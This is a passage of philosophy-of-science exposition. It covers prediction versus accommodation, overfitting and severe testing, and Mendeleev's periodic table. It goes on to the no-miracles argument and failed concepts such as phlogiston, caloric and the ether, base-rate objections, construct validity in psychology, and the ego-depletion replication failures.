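In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall replies that Maher's argument does not show that timing matters in itself. He reads it as a less well formulated version of his own view, that evidence counts for less if it was used to build the theory. Marc Lange pointed out that the list of tosses in Maher's example looks arbitrary. If the 99 results had strictly alternated between heads and tails, we would trust someone who noticed the pattern afterwards almost as much as someone who had predicted it.

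These replies seem right to me as far as the logic goes, but they leave timing with a practical role.

An outsider often cannot tell which known facts a theorist used, but can be sure the theorist did not use facts that were still unknown. This may be why falsely claiming to have predicted one's data seems so serious. *State of the field* (2013) quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that such a lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results".

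A long run of successes may also show that a predictor has a method without showing what the method is. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines a self-described psychic who makes a long series of precise predictions about a stranger's future, all of which come true. He thinks this would reasonably confirm that she is clairvoyant. But it would also support the hypothesis that she had hired a detective, and her successes alone might not distinguish between the two explanations.

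Accommodation, or fitting a theory to existing data, can even have an advantage over prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that it gives us less reason to suspect that somebody adjusted the data to fit the theory. Mendeleev's claims about tellurium show the danger of such adjustment. Its chemistry placed it before iodine, so he declared in 1869 that its atomic weight could not be 128 and must lie between 123 and 126. In his 1889 lecture he reported that the chemist Bohuslav Brauner had found a value near 125. The modern value is 127.6, higher than iodine's. The order of the elements depends on the number of protons in the nucleus, which usually rises with atomic weight but does not from tellurium to iodine.

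### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theorist overfits by matching a theory to accidental features of the data, such as measurement errors, that will not recur in new data.

Suppose a student hangs weights on a spring. Each weight stretches it by 2 cm, but each of the first four measurements is wrong by half a centimetre. The student fits a straight line to them, and then a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers and so can pass through any four such points exactly.

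| Number of weights | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 (not used in fitting) | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

The cubic curve fits all four measurements exactly, but it predicts that five weights will stretch the spring no further than one weight does. The straight line is slightly off on each of the four but predicts the fifth much more accurately.

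Successful prediction is therefore evidence that a theorist has not overfitted. Statisticians can also guard against overfitting by penalising a curve for its flexibility. John Norton's *Model Selection* discusses the Akaike Information Criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability a model gives the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If a theorist has used a good safeguard of this kind, Hitchcock and Sober's argument gives us much less reason to prefer prediction.

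A perfect fit is not always a bad sign. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new data well. The best way to find out whether a particular model does this is to test it on data not used to fit it.

### What persuaded chemists

Maher also argued from history that chemists were sceptical of Mendeleev's table until the discovery of gallium and scandium. He took the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev in 1882, as a sign that they had changed their minds. But the Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had a very similar table and had predicted no new elements. In its citation, the Society praised the regularities among known elements and did not mention gallium or scandium.

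The historian Stephen Brush looked for better evidence in chemistry journals and textbooks of the period. In 1996 he reported that Mendeleev's work had attracted little attention before the discovery of gallium, and that chemists gave some extra credit for predicting an element rather than fitting a known one into the table. But he ranked the prediction of new elements third among their reasons for accepting the periodic law. The first was that the law described how the properties of the known elements vary with atomic weight, and the second was Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights.

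One of these corrections was to the atomic weight of beryllium. Many chemists put it at about 13.5, but the element fit Mendeleev's table only at 9. Lars Fredrik Nilson and Otto Pettersson, who had earlier supported the higher figure, measured the density of beryllium chloride vapour and found that the lower one was right. Mendeleev considered this result as important as the discovery of scandium.

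Scerri and Worrall argue that Brush's own figures do not show that predictions had a special influence. Of 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, 132 did not mention the successful predictions. Of the 76 textbooks that covered the law, 33 left out the predictions. These counts are only indirect evidence, because a textbook author may describe a law without saying why people accepted it. But the counts fit poorly with the claim that two predictions outweighed the table's success with more than sixty known elements.

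Argon is another problem for predictivists. Nobody had predicted it, and when Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced it in 1895, its atomic weight of about 40 left no obvious place for it in the table. Chemists eventually gave argon and its relatives a new group. Scerri and Worrall think this accommodation did as much for the table's standing as the famous predictions. How strongly the accommodation supports the table depends on how well the whole family fitted, since a new column for argon alone would have been little more than an adjustment.

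### Severe tests

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and would probably have failed the test if it were false. This criterion does not depend directly on timing or use. The cubic curve's fit to four measurements is not a test, because a cubic would have fitted whatever the student had measured. Gallium's density was a severe test of the claim that Mendeleev was not guessing, since a guess would have missed about 97% of the time.

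A test's severity depends on the whole procedure, including how researchers chose the claim. Suppose they compare a diagnosis with 20 unrelated traits, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a link where none exists. The chance of at least one false link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they report only the link they found, it will seem to have had only a 5% chance of arising by luck.

A claim can pass a severe test with the same data used to construct it. In one of Mayo's examples, a teacher averages her students' test scores. Her claim about the average comes entirely from those scores, but if it were false, careful arithmetic would have given a different answer. Using data to build a claim is a problem only when the method would probably have produced a claim that fit the data equally well even if the claim were false.

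Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. When a patient tests positive, the claim that the patient is ill has passed a severe test, but its probability is still only about 1%. Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and that the frequency of a disease in a population is not evidence about a particular patient. Deciding whether to believe the claim still requires the prior odds.

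### How to score a record

Anyone scoring a theory's predictions should decide beforehand which predictions to count and how large an error to allow. If the allowed error is 0.15 g/cm³, Mendeleev was right about gallium's density but wrong about germanium's, which he missed by 0.18; if it is 0.2, he was right about both. The version of the theory being tested also matters, since Mendeleev drew up about 65 different periodic tables.

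Failed predictions have to count too, which is difficult when people publish mainly their successes. Suppose Mendeleev had a 30% chance of failing to get gallium's melting point roughly right if his groups were real, and a 70% chance if he was guessing. His failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying this by the ratio of 20 for gallium's density gives a combined ratio of about 9.

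How much a confirmed prediction counts for a theory also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. In 1865 the English chemist John Newlands predicted an element with an atomic weight of 73, slightly closer to germanium's 72.6 than Mendeleev's prediction of 72. The discovery of germanium was good evidence that the properties of elements recur regularly, but germanium's atomic weight gave no reason to prefer Mendeleev's table to Newlands's.

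Finally, predictions that are not independent of each other deserve less weight. A chemist who already knows the density of a metal and the formula of its oxide can make a fair guess at the oxide's density, whether or not Mendeleev's groups are real. So even if the predictions for the density of gallium and the density of its oxide each had a ratio of 20 on its own, multiplying them to get 400 would overstate the evidence. Suppose that, once the first prediction has succeeded, the second has an 80% chance of success if the groups are real and a 40% chance if they are not. The second prediction then has a ratio of only 2, and the combined ratio is 40. The same rule supports Stewart's decision to treat the five failures among the lanthanides as one mistake, but a scorer who combines related failures must also combine related successes.

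## Successful concepts that turned out to name nothing

Some theories have predicted well even though the things they described do not exist. Phlogiston helped chemists work out how to recover metals, and caloric helped Laplace calculate the speed of sound. The theory that light is a wave in an ether led to one of the most surprising correct predictions in optics. These cases are the main historical evidence against the idea that a theory is unlikely to predict so well unless the things it describes are real.

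### The no-miracles argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". By realism he meant roughly the view that our best-tested theories are close to the truth and that the things they describe exist. Philosophers say that a term refers if it names something that exists. For a single theory, the argument runs:

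1. The theory predicts well.
2. It would be a miracle for the theory to predict so well if its central terms named nothing.
3. So its central terms probably name something.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, which predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that such a success has a very high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. To illustrate, Magnus and Callender suppose that a true theory has a 95% chance of succeeding and a false one a 5% chance, which gives a ratio of 19.

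### Phlogiston

According to the phlogiston theory, a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a calx, the powder left after heating the metal strongly in air. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so chemists thought it was rich in phlogiston. This explained why heating a calx with charcoal produces metal. Inflammable air, now called hydrogen, also burns readily. If it too was rich in phlogiston, a calx heated in it should absorb the phlogiston and turn into metal.

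The English chemist Joseph Priestley reported in 1783 that this happened. He trapped inflammable air over water in a glass vessel and used a lens to focus sunlight on red lead, a calx of lead. The red lead turned into metallic lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. Priestley concluded that the calx had absorbed phlogiston from the gas.

Chemists now think that the calx, a compound of lead and oxygen, lost its oxygen to the hydrogen, which combined with it to form water. Priestley could easily overlook this water because his vessel already stood over water. His prediction succeeded because burning and the recovery of metals are opposite processes, so a substance that burns well can often reverse the burning of another. A chemist who believed only this, and had never heard of phlogiston, could have made the same prediction.

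The theory was worse at explaining changes in weight. A metal gets heavier when it turns into a calx, which is hard to explain if the metal is losing a substance but easy if it is gaining oxygen.

### Caloric

Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace built their ice calorimeter in the early 1780s. They put a warm object in a chamber surrounded by ice, with an outer layer of ice to keep out the room's heat, and weighed the water that ran out. If heat is a fluid that nobody can create or destroy, an object that gives off twice as much of it should melt twice as much ice. Some of the water clung to the ice, but the instrument still gave useful measurements of how much heat different substances hold.

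Lavoisier and Laplace also used melting ice to test the idea that breathing is a slow kind of burning. If it is, a guinea pig should melt about as much ice as burning charcoal that gives off the same amount of carbon dioxide. The guinea pig melted about 13 ounces in ten hours, and they calculated that the charcoal would have melted about 10.5. This was fair agreement for such rough measurements.

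These results depended on the assumption that heat is conserved as it passes from a warm object to ice, but not on heat being a fluid. Lavoisier and Laplace knew this. In their 1783 memoir they described both the fluid theory and the theory that heat is the motion of tiny particles, and they declined to choose between them because both implied that heat was conserved in experiments of this kind.

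Laplace later used caloric to solve an old problem about sound. Newton's formula for the speed of sound, with modern figures for air at 0 °C, gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses the air and squeezes caloric out of hiding, which warms the air. The wave passes too quickly for the heat to escape, and the warmer air springs back harder, so the sound travels faster. His correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of a ratio between two measurements of air's capacity for heat, one at constant pressure and one at constant volume. This ratio is about 1.4, so the corrected speed is

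**280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 metres per second**

Laplace had less accurate measurements of the ratio, and his first published result was a few per cent off. In the terms of the previous section, his success was not new in time, because the speed of sound was already known. It was new in use, because he took the ratio from experiments on heat and did not adjust it to fit that speed.

The correction works because compressed air gets warmer and has no time to cool. Physicists still accept this, but they now attribute the warming to the work done in compressing the air. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, had already found in 1798 that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat without limit, which no fluid stored in the metal could do. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Caloric was therefore projectible when heat merely moved from place to place, as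 in the ice calorimeter, but not when friction was producing more.

### The luminous ether

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition held by the Academy of Sciences in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. This seemed absurd, but when another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment, he found the bright spot.

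The spot appears because the centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so waves that pass the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Elsewhere in the shadow they arrive out of step and largely cancel. To calculate this, Poisson needed to assume only that something about light varies in waves and that the variations add up where waves meet. Fresnel thought the waves were movements of an ether that filled all space, but the calculation doesn't depend on what is waving.

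In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and did not find the effect they expected. Most physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein published his special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists now think light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields, which need no medium.

### Laudan's argument

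Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used cases like these to argue that a theory's success is poor evidence that its terms refer to anything real. He wrote of the bright spot, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" He listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms he thought named nothing, including phlogiston, caloric, two kinds of ether and the four humours of ancient medicine. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms referred, there were six successful ones whose terms didn't.

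Laudan also argued that theories about real things often fail. Eighteenth-century atomic theory did so badly that most chemists gave it up, and Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move had little success for about thirty years. A theory can be about something real and still be wrong about most of its properties. Laudan thought that the ether theories of the 1830s and 1840s were more successful than the atomic theories of the same period, though atoms exist and the ether does not.

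Laudan also argued that a theory can hardly be close to the truth if its central terms name nothing. So neither reference nor approximate truth can explain the success of ether theories, and realists lose their reason for inferring either from success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions the basis for the six-to-one ratio, because it is unclear how to count theories or how successful a theory must be to make the list. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well in a range of explanations and led to some confirmed predictions. The theory of humours meets that standard, but nobody would call its record miraculous.

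Later philosophers have compiled lists with more impressive successes. Peter Vickers's list includes Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the fine splitting of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. Sommerfeld derived it by assuming that electrons move in elliptical orbits, like planets. There are no such orbits, but Paul Dirac's very different 1928 theory gave the same formula. Timothy Lyons's list is more debatable because it includes Mendeleev's periodic law. Chemists still use most of Mendeleev's groups, so his law is a much weaker example than phlogiston of a concept that named nothing.

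### Were the successful parts true?

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it. Kitcher distinguishes the posits that a theory's explanations rely on from those that scientists merely presuppose. Psillos argues that the successes of the caloric theory did not depend on its claim that heat is a material fluid. On this view, the bright spot was evidence for waves that add together, which physicists still believe in, and not for the ether.

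Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy with hindsight. Realists use present-day science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two lists are almost bound to match. Psillos answers that people can often identify the parts that produced the successes without knowing what will replace the theory. Einstein, for example, accepted that the pull of the other planets explained 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, as Newton's theory implied, before he explained the rest with his own theory.

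Lavoisier and Laplace's 1783 memoir supports Psillos, since they saw that their measurements did not require a fluid. But scientists do not always see when a concept is unnecessary. Laudan reports that James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations physicists still use for light, thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. If Maxwell could not tell that the ether was unnecessary, people who use a successful concept today may not be able to tell whether theirs is necessary.

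Scientists sometimes use the false parts of a theory to derive successful results. Fresnel made assumptions about the motion of the ether to derive his equations for how much light a surface reflects, and Laplace reasoned about caloric to correct the calculated speed of sound. Vickers and Mario Alai therefore propose that a claim deserves no credit for a prediction if it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough to make that prediction. For example, "heat is a fluid that nobody can create or destroy" implies "heat is conserved when it passes from one object to another", and the ice calorimeter relied only on the weaker claim.

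This is a sensible rule, but it gives up much of what the no-miracles argument was supposed to establish. Laudan had warned that if tests support only parts of a theory, its central terms may refer to nothing even when the theory is highly successful. In all three cases, a claim about how things behave survives after the substance that gave the theory its name is dropped.

### Did only the mathematics survive?

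John Worrall suggested in 1989 that what survives is a theory's mathematical structure. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, whose main example was Fresnel's equations for reflected light. When light in air strikes glass head-on, the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

**(n − 1) / (n + 1)**

where n is the glass's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the fraction is 0.2. Brightness depends on the square of the height, so the glass reflects about 4% of the light. Maxwell's theory gives the same equation, though it describes changing fields where Fresnel described a moving ether. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was right about how light's properties are related and wrong about what light is.

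The mathematician Max Newman had already raised a problem for such views in 1928. If we learn from a theory only that some things are related in a certain pattern, and not what the things or the relations are, we learn almost nothing beyond how many things there are. For example, "Some relation puts these five coins in order" is true of any five coins, because we can always list them. To avoid this problem, structural realists have to say which relations count as real, which means claiming to know more than structure.

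Worrall's view also fits some cases better than others. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations, but the phlogiston theory had hardly any mathematics to preserve. Chemists instead kept its classification of processes.

### Did phlogiston name something after all?

Perhaps some of the discarded terms did refer. Kitcher argues that when Priestley described breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen, because that was the gas he had made and inhaled, but that the phrase referred to nothing when he used it to mean air from which the phlogiston had been removed. *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), by C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg, offered realists two replies. They could say that a theory may be approximately true even though its central terms do not refer, or they could interpret the older terms as referring. "Ether", for instance, might have named the electromagnetic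 field.

The second option is easiest to defend with a causal theory of reference, on which a term names whatever caused the observations that led people to introduce it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost every such term would then refer, since the observations nearly always have some cause. "Witch" might name whatever disease killed the cattle. Realists could keep the link between success and reference this way, but the fact that a term refers would no longer show whether the concept tracks anything like what its users had in mind.

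The electron is a better candidate than most for what "phlogiston" named. In Priestley's experiment, electrons pass from the hydrogen to the lead, so the calx did in a sense take something from the gas. But Priestley thought phlogiston was a chemical ingredient that he could collect in a jar as inflammable air, and electrons don't fit that part of his description. It seems more accurate to say that he noticed a real pattern in chemical reactions and was mistaken about its cause.

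### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument is invalid even if false theories rarely succeed, because it leaves out the prior odds that a theory is true. Suppose that 1% of candidate theories are true, that all the true ones succeed, and that 5% of the false ones do. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 true ones and 495 false ones succeed, so the probability that a successful theory is true is 100 / 595, or about 17%. The probability is this low because the likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies prior odds of only 1 to 99.

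The answer depends heavily on how many candidate theories are true:

| Share of candidate theories that are true | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same arithmetic weakens Laudan's argument. Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that successful false theories may outnumber successful true ones merely because most theories are false. If there are six successful false theories for every successful true one, as Laudan's ratio implies, and true theories are 20 times as likely to succeed as false ones, then only about 1 past theory in 121 was true. Success could still have been a good sign of truth, and it would be a more reliable one today if a larger share of current candidate theories are true.

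Such base rates may be meaningless. A doctor can find out how common a disease is, but Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could count theories in a neutral way. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that different people held different versions at different times. Counting only accepted theories would not help, because scientists accepted them largely for their success. A diagnosis can also be checked later, when infected patients develop symptoms, but a true theory shows no later sign of its truth except continued success.

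Moti Mizrahi tried to sample theories at random. He collected 124 from various sources, picked 40, and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. This is a useful check on Laudan's hand-picked list, but it cannot establish the base rate, because accepted theories may be false and sources tend to preserve the theories that prevailed.

Some philosophers think the missing base rate helps the realist. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy*, a 2022 conference paper, argues that people can neglect a base rate only if they have access to it. This clears realists of a careless mistake, but the probability they want still depends on the prior odds. Michael Devitt argues in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) that the argument is about well-established theories, not current theories in general.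 This restriction probably raises the odds, though a sceptic could question by how much.

In *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, Dawid and Hartmann (2017) give a more promising reply, which is to look at how often theories in a field succeed. If 30% of the theories tested make successful predictions, and a false theory has at most a 5% chance of doing so, then successful false theories make up at most 5% of all those tested. Successful true theories must make up the remaining 25% or more, so at least five out of six successful theories are true. The success rate sets a minimum for the base rate of true theories, so nobody has to guess it.

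Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, defends this reasoning against the objection that a new theory may have little in common with earlier ones in its field. He says that critics have to identify a relevant difference, not just suppose one. But he accepts that the argument depends on the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. If many successful theories in a field contradict one another, most of them are false, and the 5% figure must be too low. Laudan's cases give reason to doubt that figure, so the history is still relevant.

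### What success is evidence for

Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms. The prior odds in a retail argument are still uncertain, but people can at least base them on what they know about the case. They can also compare the theory with a more specific rival than "the theory is false".

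The ether hypothesis's main rival is that light behaves as a wave but has no medium. Both hypotheses make the bright spot equally probable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the spot is no evidence for the ether, though it counts strongly against a simple particle theory. To test for the ether, physicists needed an observation whose result depended on whether the ether existed, such as Michelson and Morley's. The corresponding tests for phlogiston and caloric were the weight of a calx and the heat from boring a cannon, and all three concepts failed their tests.

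A strong predictive record supports the claim that some part of a theory tracks a real regularity, though that regularity may not be what the concept names. A short record may not support even that claim. The Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the spacing of the planets, placed the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the sun. Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2 on the same scale. The rule also placed a planet at 2.8, in a gap where astronomers later found the dwarf planet Ceres at about 2.77. But it placed the next planet after Uranus at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Astronomers still disagree about whether the rule reflects anything about how planets form or is largely a coincidence.

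Atoms did much better when scientists tested whether they existed. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, which he and others had obtained from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates roughly agreed, which would be a strange coincidence unless every method was counting the same things.

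## Testing concepts of hidden psychological traits

Perrin estimated the number of molecules in several ways and checked whether the answers agreed. Psychologists who study anxiety or self-control have to do something similar, because they cannot observe the trait itself. They can only infer it from what people do, such as how they answer a questionnaire or how long they persist with a puzzle.

Psychologists usually have no better measurement to check scores for a hidden trait against. A psychologist might compare a new test of "compulsive rigidity" with psychiatrists' ratings of the same patients, but the ratings may be no more accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk.

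### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl called a trait that psychologists postulate to explain test scores a "construct". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the hidden trait it is named after. To establish it, researchers propose a network of laws connecting the trait with test scores, other traits and behaviour, and then check whether the predicted observations occur.

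Suppose a psychologist claims that a questionnaire, test X, measures proneness to anxiety. Students with high scores sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety, but it could also measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at such news too. Cronbach and Meehl add further results, all invented for the example. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures do not tend to rise or fall together.

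| Measure | Correlation with test X |
|---|---|
| Sweating after news of a failed exam | 0.50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency during painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| An established anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | negligible |

If test X measured ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims. Ambition also would not explain why high scorers think less well during electric shocks. Finding no correlation is as useful for testing what a test measures as finding a positive one.

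Each of these predictions depends on a theory of how anxious people behave as well as on the claim that test X measures anxiety, so a success supports both. A failure is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers could use this ambiguity to protect a favourite test indefinitely. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who changes the test or the theory after a failure to check the new version on fresh data.

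A test can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. But samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and different observers agree on the reading, so people now trust the thermometer over their own skin.

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour. One of their examples is a personality questionnaire scale developed on hospital patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. A disposition to ignore rules might explain both results. The prediction about the hunters was rather loose, though, because experts on the questionnaire expected them to score high on this scale, another one, or both.

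### Agreement and divergence

Two questionnaires can agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "yes" to almost anything. To tell these apart, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree, which they called convergent validity, and measures of different traits should diverge, which they called discriminant validity.

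Their review of existing data was discouraging. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' characters, and the researchers measured the same traits with a word-association test.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty | 0.74 |
| Classmates' ratings of honesty and of drive at school | 0.78 |
| Courtesy as rated by classmates and as measured by the word test | 0.13 |
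| Honesty as rated by classmates and as measured by the word test | 0.12 |

The children probably had a general impression of each classmate and gave similar ratings for everything, so the correlation of 0.74 does not show on its own that courteous children are honest. The word test may also have been flawed, but either way the data give little reason to think that anyone had measured honesty.

A test of "social intelligence" failed because three of its parts correlated more strongly with a test of general mental alertness than with one another. The three parts, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of people's mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.36 with three parts of the alertness test. People may well differ in social intelligence, but this test gave no evidence of a trait separate from general ability.

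Psychologists still cite these standards more often than they apply them. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers test their measures against a network of predictions, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Psychiatric diagnoses

Robins and Guze's 1970 scheme tests diagnoses in much the same way, using predictions about the course of the illness, its occurrence in patients' relatives and its differences from other disorders.

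In *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983) later tested the prediction about the course of illness on patients from a clinic in St Louis. They began with 500 patients with various diagnoses and kept the follow-up blind, so that the original diagnosis could not influence the later one. Patients who had met the criteria for schizophrenia usually received the same diagnosis years later. This shows that the criteria pick out something lasting, although many lasting characteristics are not illnesses.

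The fact that a proposed disorder runs in families can be weak evidence that it is real. In *Reflections on the Relationship Between Psychiatric Genetics and Psychiatric Nosology* (2006), Kendler invents "syndrome Z", whose symptoms are red hair, a large nose and a height of over six feet. Each of these runs in families, so syndrome Z does too, and it would pass Robins and Guze's family test. Most human characteristics run in families to some extent, so a proposed disorder is likely to do so whether or not it is real. The likelihood ratio for such a finding is therefore close to 1.

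Kendler thinks family and twin studies are more informative when researchers compare two disorders. Such studies have found that nearly the same genetic influences contribute to major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, while the genetic influences on depression and animal phobias overlap less. Genetic influences therefore distinguish poorly between depression and generalised anxiety disorder. But the studies cannot determine how much overlap would make them one disorder, or what psychiatrists should do if the two share genetic causes but not environmental ones.

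Robins and Guze noticed that their two groups of patients overlapped and that they could not predict every patient's outcome. They concluded that their criteria needed refining. In *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky object that there may have been no natural boundary between the groups, in which case no refinement would have removed the overlap. Robins and Guze's scheme did not allow for this possibility.

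### Ego depletion

In the late 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. They called the resulting state ego depletion. In one of their first experiments, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. All the students then tried a puzzle, not knowing that it had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the others after about 19.

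Most later experiments had the same two-task design. One group does a task that needs self-control, a comparison group does an easier version, and both then do a second task that also needs self-control. If the resource exists, the first group should do worse on the second task.

By 2010 the record looked excellent. Martin Hagger and his colleagues pooled 198 published tests in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) and found an average effect, measured as Cohen's *d*, of 0.62. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. An effect of 0.62 means that the average person in the self-control group does worse than about 73% of the comparison group. The effect was also similar across laboratories and across many of the tasks, which is the kind of varied evidence Cronbach and Meehl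 had asked for.

There were warning signs. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his own laboratory had trouble producing the effect, and that he and a colleague did the analysis partly because so many other laboratories reported success. Carter and McCullough, who had also failed to produce the effect, reanalysed Hagger's data in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (2014). They found that 151 of the 198 tests had given statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce. Experiments of that size should have given only about 110 to 125 significant results, even if the effect was as large as reported.

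Smaller experiments had also tended to report larger effects. Carter and McCullough used this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. One method gave −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero, and another gave 0.25. They preferred the lower estimate, but simulations had shown that the method behind it corrects too much when an effect is real. Hagger and Chatzisarantis thought it was too early to dismiss the effect in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”* (2014).

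Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a new test, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Preregistered means the researchers fixed their methods and analysis before collecting data. Participants in 23 laboratories pressed a key when a word on a screen contained the letter "e". The self-control group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the "e". Both groups then did a task in which they had to ignore misleading information about numbers. The average effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

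Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that this was a poor test. In older versions of the letter task, people first practised crossing out every "e", which gave them a habit to resist. The computer version left out this practice. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* conceded that researchers had used the new version less than others, but doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the result had been positive. Baumeister also co-wrote *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a reply to a later analysis by Carter, McCullough and others that included unpublished studies. The reply pointed out that the analysis's broadest estimate was still 0.43. However, that estimate was not corrected for publication bias.

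Vohs led the next large test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), so it is harder to dismiss as the work of sceptics. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures intended to deplete self-control, and the average effect size was 0.06.

| Evidence | Participants | Average per experiment or laboratory | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 published tests, pooled in 2010 | 10,782 | 54 | 0.62 |
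| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 93 | 0.04 |
| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 3,531 | 98 | 0.06 |

Vohs and her colleagues also found that their data were four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3. Someone who had thought such an effect four times as likely as no effect should therefore have come to see the two as equally likely. When they included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, and the data no longer favoured either hypothesis. The effect also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. The researchers had not planned these analyses as tests, so the results are better treated as suggestions for new experiments. A very small effect remains possible, but one of 0.62 does not look credible for the procedures they used.

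### Publication bias

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published. Carter and McCullough describe the case of 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the American regulator. Of all the registered trials, 51% were positive, compared with 94% of those published in journals. The average effect was 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the full set.

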